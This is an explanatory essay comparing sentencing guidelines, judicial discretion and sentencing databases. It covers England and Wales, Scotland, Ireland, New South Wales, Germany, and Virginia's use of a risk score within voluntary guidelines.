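American federal judges resisted guidelines from a commission that needed only a minority of its members to be judges. In England and Wales, judges hold most of the seats on the Sentencing Council, which writes the guidelines, and senior judges have publicly defended it against ministers. In the early 1980s, however, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales refused to let a team of academics ask judges how they chose their sentences.

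### The halted Oxford study

Andrew Ashworth, a legal scholar, led a team from Oxford's Centre for Criminological Research that set out, with a Home Office grant, to study sentencing in the Crown Court, which tries the more serious crimes. The team completed a pilot, but in 1981 Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, refused to let the study continue.

Ashworth and his colleagues gave Lane's reasons in *Sentencing in the Crown Court*, their 1984 report on the pilot. Lane did not think that research into judges' attitudes and reasoning would produce an accurate picture. He considered sentencing an art and not a science, and he believed that the more judges were pressed to explain themselves, the less realistic their explanations would become.

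When an MP asked why the project had stopped, a Home Office minister replied that the decision followed discussions between the Oxford centre and the judiciary, "in which the Home Office was not involved" (Hansard's *HC Deb 25 February 1982 vol 18 c450W* (1982)). The government thus let judges end a study it had offered to fund. The judiciary did not object to all research, since according to an earlier answer in Hansard, courts had cooperated fully with a pilot for a separate sentencing project that the Home Office planned to run itself.

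The bias blind spot supports Lane's point about explanations, but that point is a reason to compare judges' explanations with their sentences rather than leave both unexamined. His attitude also persisted after him. Pina-Sánchez (2019), in *Could Sentencing be as much of a Science*, complained that practitioners still thought of sentencing as an art that nobody could measure, and that the Judicial Office, which supports the judiciary, prevented researchers from contacting sentencers.

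### From appeal judgments to a council

Lane was willing to put numbers on sentences himself. In 1982 he used a drug smuggling appeal to tell trial judges what sentences to pass for different quantities of drugs. In 1986 he gave similar guidance on rape, in a judgment reproduced in Crimeline's *Billam and others* (2017). Because 95 per cent of rapists sentenced in the Crown Court in 1984 had received immediate custody, he concentrated on the length of sentences. He set a starting point of five years for an adult convicted after a trial where there were no aggravating or mitigating factors, and eight years where, for example, the man had broken into the victim's home.

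Counsel's *Improbable revolutionary* describes David Thomas as a Cambridge academic who edited reports of sentencing appeals and wanted more structure and consistency. Thomas was as much an outsider as Ashworth, but he organised decisions judges had already made, while Ashworth wanted to ask judges why they made them.

Parliament then moved the work to specialist bodies in stages. An advisory panel began proposing guidelines to the Court of Appeal in 1999, and from 2004 a Sentencing Guidelines Council issued them. Courts had to "have regard" to these guidelines, so they were roughly advisory. In January 2008 the government set up a working group under an appeal judge, Lord Justice Gage, to consider a more structured system (Prison Reform Trust, *Creating a sentencing commission for England and Wales*). The group rejected an American-style grid.

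In its reply to the group's consultation, the body representing circuit judges, who do most Crown Court sentencing, accepted that Parliament and ministers should have a say on guidelines but wanted the independent council to make the final decision (quoted in Roberts, *The politicisation of sentencing guidance in England & Wales*). A few months earlier Sir Igor Judge, who would soon be Lord Chief Justice, had described sentencing as "a human skill, a skill in humanity, not a science" (Firth, 2007, *The art of sentencing*). He sounded like Lane, but English judges had by then worked with guidelines for years, so they could evidently call sentencing an art and still accept written guidance on it.

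The Sentencing Council replaced the earlier bodies in 2010. Eight of its 14 members are judges or magistrates, the mostly unpaid lay people who hear less serious cases. The Lord Chief Justice appoints these eight, and the Lord Chancellor, the cabinet minister responsible for justice, appoints the remaining six. Each needs the other's agreement. The Council tests its draft guidelines on volunteer judges and magistrates before consulting the public (Sentencing Council, *Foreword by the Chairman*).

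Its guidelines also bind courts more strongly than the earlier ones did. They are presumptive, meaning a court must follow them unless it is satisfied that doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice.

### One guideline, step by step

The Sentencing Council's guideline on rape covers sentences from four to 19 years, although the legal maximum is life. The judge first places the offence in one of three categories of harm and one of two categories of culpability. Each combination has a starting point and a range.

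| Harm | Higher culpability | Lower culpability |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 (most serious) | 15 years (13 to 19) | 12 years (10 to 15) |
| Category 2 | 10 years (9 to 13) | 8 years (7 to 9) |
| Category 3 | 7 years (6 to 9) | 5 years (4 to 7) |

Suppose a man with no previous convictions rapes a woman he knows, and none of the listed factors for greater harm or higher culpability applies. The starting point is five years, as it was in 1986. If he planned the attack to a significant degree, his culpability is higher and the starting point rises to seven years. If the judge also finds that the woman suffered severe psychological harm, the case moves to category 2 and the starting point rises to ten.

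That last finding gives the judge considerable discretion, because every rape is likely to cause psychological harm and the judge has to decide whether this victim's was severe. The Court of Appeal has held that a judge can do so from the victim's own statement, without an expert. Whether harm is "severe" is contestable, and a finding that it is can add three years to the sentence.

The judge then adjusts the sentence for other circumstances, such as previous convictions or remorse. The guideline assigns no points or months to these, and the judge may consider factors it does not list. In the first version of the case, a judge impressed by the man's remorse might reduce the sentence from five years to four and a half.

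The judge next applies the reduction for a guilty plea, where the Council left less room for discretion. Judges used to give the maximum reduction for a plea at the first available opportunity, and could decide when it had been reasonable to expect one. Since June 2017, a defendant has normally had to plead guilty at the first stage of proceedings to get the full one-third reduction. A writer for The Justice Gap, a law magazine, complained that this further fettered judicial discretion. The man in the example would get three years if he pleaded guilty in time.

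Even so, his judge has far more freedom than an American judge had under the binding federal guidelines. The range for the least serious kind of rape spans three years, compared with eight months for the unarmed robber on the federal grid. The statutory duty requires only that the sentence, before any reduction for a guilty plea, fall within the range for the whole offence, which is wider than the range for the category. A judge who starts at five years and chooses nine has complied with that duty, although the defendant could appeal against the sentence as excessive.

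### How closely judges follow the guidelines

Between October 2010 and March 2015, the Council asked Crown Court judges to fill in a form whenever they sentenced someone for an offence covered by the survey. According to the results, the great majority of sentences fell within the offence ranges. But a range can be as wide as four to 19 years, which makes it hard to fall outside, so the results do not mean that English judges are more obedient than American judges.

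Pina-Sánchez and his colleagues used a more informative measure. They predicted each assault sentence from the factors in the guideline and treated the differences they could not explain as possible inconsistency. These differences fell by a modest 7 per cent after the Council introduced a new assault guideline, and some of the fall may have had other causes. Judges may also have had good reasons for some of the remaining differences, because the guideline does not list every relevant factor.

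Official data recorded the court but not the judge, so the researchers collected judges' names from sentencing remarks published online. They found that differences between judges were three times as large as differences between courts. Courts publish remarks mainly in newsworthy cases, so the ratio may not hold for ordinary ones. But it suggests that a political debate about whether Bristol and Birmingham sentence alike had left out the larger problem of differences between judges.

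There is less evidence about what judges think of the guidelines. Lady Justice May, who became the Council's chair in October 2025, wrote that most judges and magistrates in criminal cases see them as "intrinsic and indispensable to their work" (Sentencing Council, 2026). She is well placed to know, but she chairs the body that writes them and cited no survey. The Council's work programme for 2026 included collecting new sentencing data from all Crown Court locations and doing research with sentencers on how they use particular guidelines (Sentencing Council, 2025).

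### The 2025 dispute over pre-sentence reports

On 5 March 2025 the Council published a revised guideline on when to impose community sentences and prison. It called pre-sentence reports "pivotal" (Mental Health Law Online, 2025, *Imposition of community and custodial sentences*) and said a court would normally need one for certain groups of offenders, including women, young adults, pregnant offenders, victims of domestic abuse, people facing a first prison sentence, and members of ethnic, cultural or faith minorities.

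The row arose because the list included minorities. Shabana Mahmood, the Lord Chancellor, asked the Council to remove the list. On 28 March she said it amounted to "differential treatment", under which race, culture or religion might influence the outcome of a case. *Two Tier Justice*, an attack on the Council by the think tank Policy Exchange, quotes her statement and argues that white or male offenders would not qualify unless they could fit themselves into another group.

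Lord Justice William Davis, the Council's chairman at the time, replied that Mahmood's officials had been fully briefed, and that ministers of both main parties, or their representatives, had known of the plans since 2022 without objecting (Scottish Legal News, *England*). He also argued that because the state prosecutes offenders, it should not determine their sentences, and that ministers would breach this principle if they dictated guidelines.

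Courts already had to obtain a report before passing a prison or community sentence unless they considered one unnecessary. The guideline listed groups of offenders for whom judges should be slow to decide that a report was unnecessary, and judges could still order reports for anyone else. Many white men would also have qualified for the list, for instance because they had never been to prison. New Law Journal's *Furore over judges' guideline* (2025) overstated the guideline by describing it as requiring reports for the listed groups.

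Mahmood's objection still had some force. A defendant who gets a report may have a better chance of avoiding prison, because the report recommends sentencing options. Naming ethnic and faith minorities therefore gave their members some advantage in borderline cases, even if the aim was to correct a disadvantage elsewhere. Whether a court should use group membership in this way is both a political and a legal question.

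The Council first refused to change the guideline, then suspended it the day before it was due to take effect, as Mahmood was about to introduce a bill to block it. The Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act became law on 19 June 2025 (UK Parliament, *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025*, 2025). It bars guidelines on pre-sentence reports from singling out offenders by personal characteristics. The ban covers much more than race and religion, and the charity Working Chance warned in *A step backward* that judges would sentence people without knowing enough about their circumstances.

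The Act did not stop judges from ordering reports for these offenders. It also left earlier Court of Appeal decisions in place, including one from 2024 on the need for reports on pregnant women. Judges can therefore still use their judgments to develop a rule that the Council may no longer include in a guideline.

### A minister's consent

*Sentencing Act 2026, Section 20* (2026), in force since 22 March 2026, requires the Sentencing Council to get the consent of both the Lord Chief Justice and the Lord Chancellor before it issues a definitive guideline. Either may refuse only if they consider refusal necessary to maintain public confidence in the criminal justice system, and must then give Parliament a written reason.

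*Sentencing Act 2026, Section 19* (2026) requires the Council to submit a business plan to the Lord Chancellor every year, listing the guidelines it intends to prepare and its other activities. The Lord Chancellor can refuse the plan and must then tell Parliament why, but the section sets no test for refusing. The minister in charge of the bill said that discussing the plan early would reduce the risk of later disagreements (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Sentencing Bill Debate*). Roberts, a former member of the Council, finds the power to refuse a plan as troubling as the veto, since a minister can use it to keep a subject off the Council's agenda.

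The case for requiring ministers to consent to guidelines is that guidelines are policy. Parliament sets a maximum sentence of life for rape, but the Council's table has more influence on how long most rapists spend in prison. Voters do not elect the Council's members and cannot remove them. Ministers also argued that the public would have more confidence in guidelines that an elected politician had approved.

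Roberts replies that the House of Commons Justice Committee already examined draft guidelines and questioned the Council's chair. He argues that if democratic accountability were the aim, guidelines would go to Parliament for approval, not to one minister. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, suggested that if politicians had to approve guidelines, the committee should do so alongside the Lady Chief Justice.

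Another weakness of the public confidence test is that the public is badly informed about sentencing. In *Sentence Inflation, its Causes and Consequences for Prisons, Rehabilitation and Public Finances*, Lord Burnett (2026), a former Lord Chief Justice, cites a poll in which most people thought sentences had become shorter over the previous 25 years. The average prison sentence for more serious offences actually rose from 16 months in 1993 to 22 months in 2025. A minister who blocks a guideline to preserve public confidence might therefore be acting on a mistaken public belief. Burnett does accept that the Council must reflect changes in the law, even when those changes follow the public mood.

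The democratic argument about who should have the last word on sentencing policy seems right, but it does not require a ministerial veto. In 2025, Parliament overruled the Council by a public vote in less than four months. A veto is quicker and avoids a public stand-off, which is useful to a government but makes the decision easier to hide. The duty to publish reasons only partly solves this, because the Council may drop a proposal that it expects the minister to refuse.

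### Does it matter to judges who writes the rules?

The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told *The Times* in December 2025 that the plans could undermine judges' confidence in the Council and lead its judicial members to resign. Judges were defending a body whose purpose is to limit their own discretion. They objected to a minister's control over the guidelines, whereas the American judges who resigned had objected to the guidelines themselves.

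Authorship may explain the contrast, but English guidelines also constrain judges less than the binding federal grid did. They have wider ranges and a broader exception, and they developed gradually out of judges' own decisions. Authorship may have contributed to these differences too, since judges who write rules for other judges are likely to leave room for discretion. It is therefore hard to tell whether judges accept the guidelines because colleagues wrote them or because they find the requirements acceptable.

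The events of 2025 and 2026 distinguish objections to who controls guidelines from objections to their content better than the comparison with America does. Section 20 changed who approves guidelines without changing any sentencing range, and senior judges objected before any minister had used the power. They therefore cannot have been reacting to the severity or rigidity of the rules. Roberts goes further and argues that judges' worries about the independence of guideline bodies are the main reason Canada and New Zealand have no guidelines. That explanation is too simple for New Zealand, where Parliament legislated for a sentencing council in 2007 but a new government chose not to set it up.

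The objectors were mostly senior judges, who deal with ministers and care about the judiciary's standing as an institution. Judges with a heavy load of routine cases may care more about whether a guideline's sentencing table is clear. If trial judges shared the senior judges' concern, they might follow guidelines issued since March 2026 less readily than older ones.

The early guidelines under the new system are unlikely to provoke them. In May 2026 the Sentencing Council issued one for offences connected with hare coursing, in which people set dogs on hares. After consultation it had added harm to animals and farmland to the most serious category and dropped group size as a measure of culpability. The Lord Chancellor and the Lady Chief Justice both consented to the guideline, and they also agreed that the Council could keep its existing procedure for minor changes that follow from new laws.

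In June 2026 the Council began a new consultation on amending the guideline that started the dispute. The proposed changes include guidance on when a court may send someone to prison immediately despite a new presumption that sentences of 12 months or less should be suspended (Sentencing Council, *Imposition of community and custodial guideline*). The consultation closed on 2 September, and the Council needs both consents before it can issue the amended guideline.

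## Sentencing databases in Scotland, New South Wales and Germany

Scottish judges tried to make sentencing more consistent without guidelines. From 1993 they worked with researchers at the University of Strathclyde on a database that would show them the sentences other judges had imposed in similar cases. The judges had asked for the database and helped to design it, but by 2010 it had largely fallen out of use. In New South Wales, judges still routinely use figures from a database developed under a 1986 law, although Australia's highest court has repeatedly ruled that such figures cannot determine a sentence.

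### What the Scottish judges asked for

The judges of Scotland's High Court of Justiciary, who try the country's gravest crimes and hear criminal appeals, seemed unlikely to want a sentencing database. According to Cyrus Tata's *Sentencing in Scotland*, senior Scottish judges had traditionally been suspicious of any sentencing "policy", because they regarded every case as unique and thought a policy would undermine their independence. They mostly avoided stating a usual sentence for particular crimes. Tata knew the judges well, since he and his colleague Neil Hutton were among the researchers who built the database.

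Judges found a database easier to accept than a guideline because it contained no policy. *Assessing Methodological Approaches to Sentencing Data Analysis* (Gormley, 2022), a report for Ireland's sentencing guidelines committee, describes the Scottish system as an alternative to guidelines and mandatory minimum sentences, some of which ministers were then proposing. Judges could choose whether to consult the database and could ignore what they found.

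Suppose a judge is considering seven years for a man who robbed a shop with a knife. She searches the database by type of crime and some details of the case, and sees the spread of sentences in similar cases, including any that the appeal court changed. If most are between four and six years, she may still decide on seven, but she can first change the search to see whether the pattern shifts, or read other judges' notes on what had mattered to them.

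The hard part was deciding which cases were similar. If the robber also stabbed a customer and stole a car, and received ten years for everything, official records would usually list the case under one main offence, which an administrator often picks. Listing the ten years under robbery would make robbery sentences look harsher than they are. The Strathclyde team therefore let judges search either by main offence or by the whole course of conduct, because judges often think of an episode as one story rather than a list of separate crimes.

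No official records contained enough detail for this, so the researchers took the data from old court papers. Later, the judges' clerks recorded new cases on a template. The database eventually held about 15,000 cases spanning 15 years, and Gormley ranks it among the most detailed in the world. According to the University of Strathclyde's *Influence on judicial decision making and increased public understanding of sentencing practice*, the Scottish Office and the courts administration paid for the research through four grants between 1993 and 2002.

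The Lawyer's *Scots judges back sentencing system* reported in October 1996 that High Court judges had welcomed the project. The article summarised a feasibility report by Strathclyde's own law school, and the judges' welcome does not show that they used the system.

### How it lapsed

The senior judges never let the public use the system, saying it was still a pilot. The court service took it over from the university but declined to adopt the training and quality checks the researchers had recommended. A new head of the criminal appeal court did not promote it. Clerks saw no need to keep entering cases, and as the records went out of date, judges consulted them less. Gormley gives no figures for this decline, so it is unclear how many judges used the system when use was highest.

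In 2006 the Sentencing Commission for Scotland, an official body, relied on "a significant body of anecdotal evidence" to conclude that sentencing was inconsistent. By then the High Court had collected thousands of detailed sentencing records. These covered only the most serious crimes and could not have shown whether sentencing was consistent in the lower courts, where most sentencing takes place. They would still have been better evidence about the High Court than anecdotes were.

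Little has replaced them. *Justice That Works*, the final report of the more recent Scottish Sentencing and Penal Policy Commission, describes Scottish justice data as fragmented, outdated and often on paper.

### Tata's explanation

Tata (2000), in *Resolute ambivalence*, asked why judiciaries adopt sentencing databases but don't make them part of the court's routine work. Judges accept a database because it only describes past sentences and they don't have to consult it. But those features also leave it without authority, so judges can ignore it without having to explain themselves to an appeal court, as they might if they ignored a guideline.

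The database therefore needs another source of authority. Tata emphasized leadership by senior judges and use by lawyers. If a defence lawyer can tell the court that most similar robbers received four to six years, the judge has a reason to look at the figures and to explain a sentence of seven. But this also makes the database feel more like a guideline, which many of the judges wanted to avoid. That would explain their ambivalence, because each step that gave the database more influence would also have reduced the freedom it was meant to protect.

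Judges backed the database when ministers were threatening to restrict their discretion, and neglected it once the threat had faded. Hutton and Tata wrote in 2010 that "in the absence of immediate political pressure on the judiciary" the system had been left to atrophy. The timing suggests that judges wanted the database mainly as an answer to politicians who complained about inconsistency, and that help with sentencing was secondary.

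That suspicion is plausible about the judiciary as an institution, but less plausible about each judge. The judges who spent years helping to classify cases were not the leaders who later let the system lapse. Some of those judges may well have wanted the information for its own sake, and needed the political threat only to persuade reluctant colleagues.

Later events in Scotland also suggest that the prospect of guidelines is not enough to make judges want a database. According to the Scottish Sentencing Council's *Sentencing videos* page, judges first had to take a guideline into account from 26 November 2018. The old database was not revived in the years before that. But judges had found another way to keep control, because the High Court has to approve the council's guidelines before they take effect.

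The people who built the system also wrote most of its history. Gormley relies heavily on Tata and Hutton, and Strathclyde's account is a submission about the benefits of the university's research. The builders have an obvious reason to blame neglect rather than their product. The judges may have found, like those Pruss met in Pennsylvania, that the tool gave them nothing they wanted. Hutton (2013), in *From intuition to database*, retold the history using actor-network theory, a sociological approach that treats people, documents and machines as parts of one network. This version gives more weight to the clerks and their templates than an account of judges' motives does, but it comes from the same team.

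Ireland is a better test because it copied the idea and corrected two of the supposed mistakes. Tata advised the Irish judges that secrecy had been a key reason the Scottish system lost momentum, and they opened their database to everyone in 2010. A committee of judges stayed in charge. The database had more than 8,900 visits in 2011, but it too stopped, reportedly for lack of money, so public access and committed judges were evidently not enough to sustain it. It was also small, with just over 1,000 cases at its launch in a country whose courts handle about half a million criminal matters a year.

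### Why the New South Wales database survived

The New South Wales database belongs to the Judicial Commission, a permanent public body that also trains the state's judges and examines complaints about them. *JIRS for dummies*, Biscoe's guide to the Judicial Information Research System (JIRS), traces the database to the Judicial Officers Act 1986 and its aim of helping courts "to achieve consistency in imposing sentences". The Act allows the Commission to monitor sentences and share information about them for that purpose. The Commission has its own staff to do this work, and they remain responsible for entering new cases when the state's senior judges change.

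JIRS also contains judgments, statutes and other legal material, so a judge may open it to check the maximum penalty for an offence and find the sentencing statistics in the same system. *Use and Limitations of Sentencing Statistics* (Potas, 2004) describes separate sets of statistics for the children's court, the local courts and the higher courts. After the state changed its penalties in September 2018, the Commission added the new penalties to the statistics, along with a filter for domestic violence offences (LSJ's *New sentencing statistics now available on the Judicial Information Research System*).

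| Country or state | Who ran the database | Who could use it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | Senior judges and a university, then the court service | Judges | Fell out of date |
| Ireland | A committee of judges | Anyone | Stopped, reportedly for lack of money |
| New South Wales | A permanent commission | Judges, lawyers and agencies; others for a substantial fee | Survives |

The New South Wales system outlasted the Scottish one even though its data was generally cruder. Potas notes that the New South Wales statistics count cases by principal offence, the method the Scottish researchers worked hard to improve on. A JIRS bar chart of robbery sentences can therefore include a robber who also stabbed a customer. There are exceptions, such as the records for environmental crime, which according to Biscoe cover a wider range of facts about the offence and the offender.

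This supports Tata's emphasis on institutions. It fits less well with the idea that judges keep a database only while politicians threaten them, unless the threat in New South Wales has lasted for decades. Lawyers there can also use the system, so a judge who doesn't look up the figures may still hear about them in court.

New South Wales also has rules alongside its data. In 1998 its Court of Criminal Appeal began to issue guideline judgments, in which it told trial judges how to sentence common types of case. The court used the Commission's statistics to develop these rules, but judges wrote them themselves.

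### Instinctive synthesis

Australian judges normally sentence by "instinctive synthesis", in which they identify all the relevant factors, weigh them together and settle on a figure only at the end, rather than adding and subtracting along the way. The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, endorsed this method in *Markarian v The Queen* (2005). A man had pleaded guilty to taking part in the supply of heroin, and the New South Wales appeal court had lengthened his sentence after starting from a maximum penalty and making deductions. The High Court held that this approach was wrong.

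A judge working in stages might sentence a remorseful burglar with a long criminal record by starting with three years, adding one for the record and taking off six months for the remorse. Under instinctive synthesis, she considers the burglary, the record and the remorse together and arrives at three and a half years without giving each a number. She can still state a separate discount for a guilty plea. The US federal grid is almost the opposite of instinctive synthesis.

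Justice Michael McHugh defended instinctive synthesis in *Markarian*, arguing that sentencing involves a value judgment and that arithmetic makes it look more exact than it is. Justice Michael Kirby disliked the phrase because it suggested that judges relied on private intuition when they ought to explain themselves. Both had a point. The three years in the staged calculation are themselves a judgment, so the total is only as sound as that first number. But writing down the stages lets the burglar see that his record added a year to his sentence, and he may be able to challenge that on appeal.

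### What the figures can show

New South Wales courts had begun to limit how judges used sentencing statistics before *Markarian*. *The establishment of an environmental crime sentencing database in New South Wales* (Preston and Donnelly, 2008) starts its review of the law with *R v Bloomfield* (1998), in which the state's chief justice, James Spigelman, set out principles for using statistics. They could indicate general trends, and were more useful when there were many similar cases, but judges had to treat them with caution.

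The High Court went further. In *Wong v The Queen* (2001), it rejected a table, issued by the New South Wales appeal court, that set out sentence ranges for drug couriers by the weight of the drugs. It reasoned that a list of past sentences is of little use without the principles that connect them. In *Hili v The Queen* (2010), a tax fraud case, it held that consistency means applying the same principles, not reaching the same numbers. Judges may check a proposed sentence against past ones, but the fact that past sentences fall within a range does not show that the range is right.

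In *R v Pham* (2015), the High Court held that a Victorian appeal court should have considered sentencing practice across Australia when it reduced a heroin importer's sentence, because importing heroin is a federal crime. The Victorian court had looked at what Victorian judges usually imposed.

The most direct test came from Victoria, where a statute requires judges to consider current sentencing practices. The state has no English-style guidelines, but Gormley notes that its Sentencing Advisory Council publishes short statistical bulletins on particular offences, and that judges have cited them. In *DPP v Dalgliesh* (2017), the state's appeal court thought that sentences for incest had become too low, but upheld a lenient sentence because it matched the usual pattern. The High Court unanimously held that this was a mistake, because current practice was one factor to consider and could not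 oblige a court to repeat an unjust sentence.

A court can accept the data but deny them authority because a record of what judges did is only evidence of what they ought to do. Suppose a judge is considering three years for a burglar, and four out of five comparable burglars received between one and two. If he targeted an elderly woman who has since been afraid to live alone, the judge may have a good reason for the extra year. If she can find nothing unusual about the case, the figures suggest that three years is too severe. She cannot tell from a bar chart which is true, because it does not include the other judges' reasons. She also cannot tell from it whether all those judges were too lenient, as the Victorian court thought judges had been in incest cases.

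This reasoning is sound, but it makes it easy for a judge to dismiss the figures, since almost every burglary has some unusual feature. It resembles the Wisconsin rule that a judge may consider a risk score but not rely on it. In both cases it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the judge has used the information properly, and instinctive synthesis makes this harder because the judge need not say how much weight any factor received.

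The figures may still influence appeals more than one would expect from the doctrine. An offender who cannot identify a specific error by the judge must argue that the sentence is so severe that the judge must have made one. To do that, the offender needs to know what sentences are normal, and the obvious source is a record of past sentences. The High Court has ruled that such a record cannot prove the offender's case, but it would be unwise to appeal without one.

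### The German congress of 2018

In September 2018 the Deutscher Juristentag, a national congress of judges, prosecutors, other lawyers and academics, met in Leipzig to debate whether Germany needed a new sentencing law. The criminal law session was titled "Sentencing Guidelines vs. Free Judicial Discretion" (*Strafzumessung = Sentencing* (2021)). The Juristentag's resolutions are non-binding recommendations to the legislature. Johannes Kaspar, a law professor at Augsburg, wrote the expert opinion for the debate and later described what happened to his proposals (Kaspar (2020), in *Zur aktuellen Diskussion über die Strafzumessung im deutschen Recht*).

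German law gives judges great freedom. Manslaughter, including its less serious and especially serious forms, carries anything from one year to life. A Slovenian judge in Plesničar's study envied the German list of sentencing factors, but Kaspar finds the list vague because it is open-ended and lacks instructions for weighing the factors. In practice, judges impose most sentences in the lowest third of the permitted range, and average sentences do not jump when the legislature raises a range.

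German judges follow what is usual locally. Experienced colleagues tell newcomers the going rate, and some courts have written it down in informal guidelines. Judges were therefore already using data about past sentences, but they had no public database and the data came mostly from their own region. Kaspar cites a study by Volker Grundies which found that courts in Bavaria punish considerably more severely than courts elsewhere, especially in the north, and that sentences also differ clearly within states. Researchers had found regional gaps as early as 1931, and in general the gaps remain after allowing for the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record.

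Kaspar nevertheless advised against American-style guidelines. He thought a grid gave too much weight to easily measured factors, such as the quantity of drugs, and so treated different crimes as if they were alike. He also blamed the federal guidelines for a steep rise in punishment, and thought that since *Booker* the elaborate calculation was hardly worth doing. The congress clearly agreed with him, but it voted on the American model. The criminal law scholar Tatjana Hörnle, who preferred the English model, criticised this narrow comparison. A lawyer who rejected the federal grid in Leipzig might have accepted something like the English guideline on rape, which has wider ranges.

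The congress also rejected much milder limits, including Kaspar's proposal that previous convictions should not increase a sentence by more than a third. Under this limit, a shoplifter whose latest theft deserved three months could get no more than four, however long his record. Kaspar attributes the result to practitioners, traditionally the largest group at the congress, who apparently wanted to keep their wide latitude. His account may be biased because he lost the vote, and the voters were not all judges. Opponents of another of his proposals, to make restoring public peace the main aim of sentencing, feared it would weaken the principle that punishment must not exceed guilt, which protects defendants rather than judges' freedom.

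Judges would probably have found the cap easy to comply with, as Kaspar partly concedes, because nobody can know for certain what sentence a theft would have deserved without the criminal record. A judge who thinks four and a half months right for the shoplifter need only decide that the theft alone deserved just under three and a half.

The congress did support two changes to the wording of the law. It wanted sentences to reflect the wrong for which the offender is to blame, rather than the vaguer notion of "guilt", and the offender's "attitude" to be removed from the list of factors. These changes may improve the reasons judges give, but neither provides numerical guidance.

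*Für ein gerechteres und voraussehbares Strafzumessungsrecht* (2018), a paper by the ASJ, a group of Social Democratic lawyers, called for clearer sentencing law and for compulsory nationwide sentencing statistics as part of a planned law on criminal justice data. A judge in Munich could learn from national figures whether judges in Hamburg give shorter sentences for the same crime, which she cannot learn from colleagues in her own court.

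They could not show her which city was right. Kaspar points out that the constitutional guarantee of equality would be satisfied if either the south became more lenient or the north became harsher. He argues that the state must use the mildest punishment that serves its purpose, and since the northern courts seem to keep the peace with shorter sentences, the others should move towards them. If judges followed a national average instead, sentences would fall in the south but rise in Hamburg.

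## Virginia: a risk score inside voluntary guidelines

The sentencing forms given to judges in Virginia include a recommended sentencing range and, in many drug and property cases, a risk assessment of the defendant. Judges may disregard both. They sentence in line with the guidelines in about four cases out of five, but when the risk assessment recommends a lighter alternative to the usual prison or jail term, they impose one only about half the time.

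### Why the commission added a score

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required prisoners to serve at least 85 per cent of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, legislators asked the state's new sentencing commission to find a way to divert the least risky quarter of the drug and property offenders bound for prison or jail. The Virginia Code (2014) refers to a risk instrument "for use in all felony cases", but the commission built one for drug, theft and fraud cases and another for sex offenders. It tried the first in six judicial circuits from 1997 and introduced a revised version statewide in July 2002.

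The guidelines that contain the score have little legal force. A judge who departs from them must file a written explanation, but failing to do so is not grounds for appeal, according to the practice guide *Discretionary Sentencing Guidelines*. This gives Virginia's judges more freedom than federal judges have under their advisory guidelines.

Judges also need to change little to follow Virginia's ranges for nonviolent offenders. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) explains that for those with no violent record, the ranges reflect the time similar offenders served before the state abolished parole. The commission is part of the judicial branch, and the state's chief justice appoints its chair and six judges among its other 17 members.

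### A theft case on the forms

Suppose a 24-year-old man pleads guilty to a theft in 2003. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the guideline worksheets, which first establish whether the guidelines recommend probation, jail or prison. If they recommend probation, nobody assesses his risk, because he has no jail or prison term to be diverted from. Here they recommend 14 to 26 months in prison.

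He has no violent convictions and his offence carries no mandatory prison term, so the same official fills in a risk worksheet. The version used from 2002 to 2013 gave points for the type of offence, any additional offences, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests, and past convictions and time in prison or jail. To build it, the commission searched the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders for facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years. It then set a cutoff meant to pick out the quarter with the lowest risk.

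If everything except the man's age leaves him five points below the cutoff, the 13 points for being under 30 put him eight points above it. The "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box on the cover sheet stays empty, and the judge sees only the range of 14 to 26 months. Without the points for age, the official would have ticked the box, and the judge could have imposed probation or a shorter term in a local jail without departing from the guidelines. Age counts heavily in the score, since five or more previous incarcerations added only nine points.

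The score itself appears further back in the worksheets, with no estimate of how many people with that score reoffend. The commission thus turned a prediction into something close to a guideline recommendation, though a weak one. A tick permits the judge to be lenient, but a judge who ignores it and imposes 20 months in prison also complies with the guidelines.

### How often judges followed the tick

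Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and John Monahan, a psychologist, obtained the commission's data for the year to June 2016, when 8,443 offenders were eligible for the assessment. Of those with a recorded result, 46 per cent scored low enough to be recommended for alternative punishment.

| Result of the risk assessment | Offenders | Received an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (box ticked) | 3,396 | 42% |
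| Higher risk (box empty) | about 4,020 | 23% |
| No result recorded | about 1,030 | 40% |

Low-risk offenders were more likely to receive an alternative sentence, but most did not. Almost half of the alternative sentences included time in a local jail. These were still shorter than a typical prison sentence, since jail terms lasted a year at most and the median prison sentence for these offences was 30 months.

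The high rate in the last row probably reflects plea bargaining. Officials are less likely to complete the risk form when the prosecution and defence have already agreed a specific sentence, and some of those agreements will have been for probation or treatment.

Judges all had the same risk assessment tool but differed widely in how often they gave alternatives. One gave them to 7 per cent of low-risk offenders and another to 85 per cent. For higher-risk offenders the rates ran from zero to 60 per cent, so a higher-risk offender could have a much better chance of an alternative before one judge than a low-risk offender had before another. Across the state's 31 circuits, the rate for low-risk offenders ranged from 22 to 67 per cent. Some judges may have had few such cases, which makes extreme percentages more likely, and Garrett and Monahan did not claim to know how much variation was too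 much.

### What the judges said

Between November 2017 and January 2018, the researchers posted an anonymous survey to all 161 of Virginia's circuit judges, who handle felony cases. Eighty-five (53 per cent) replied.

About eight in ten judges thought that the sentence for a drug or property offence should depend partly on the risk that the offender would commit another crime, not only on how serious the offence was and how much the offender was to blame. A similar share said they were familiar or very familiar with the risk assessment. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, several judges could not find the tool's note on the form. Virginia's tool had been in use for 15 years by then, and its recommendation appears directly under the guideline range.

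Judges who knew about the assessment did not always use it. About half of the judges said they always or almost always considered it, and another third said they usually did. About half said they gave equal weight to the tool and their own experience, while 38 per cent said they relied mainly on experience. One judge reported paying very little attention to the risk worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics". *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) also quotes this remark.

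Judges complained most often about the options they had for low-risk offenders. Seven in ten rated the drug, mental health and other programmes in their area as less than adequate, and a further 5 per cent said such programmes hardly existed. One reported a 13-week wait for a first mental health interview. Three-quarters said more programmes would change how they sentenced.

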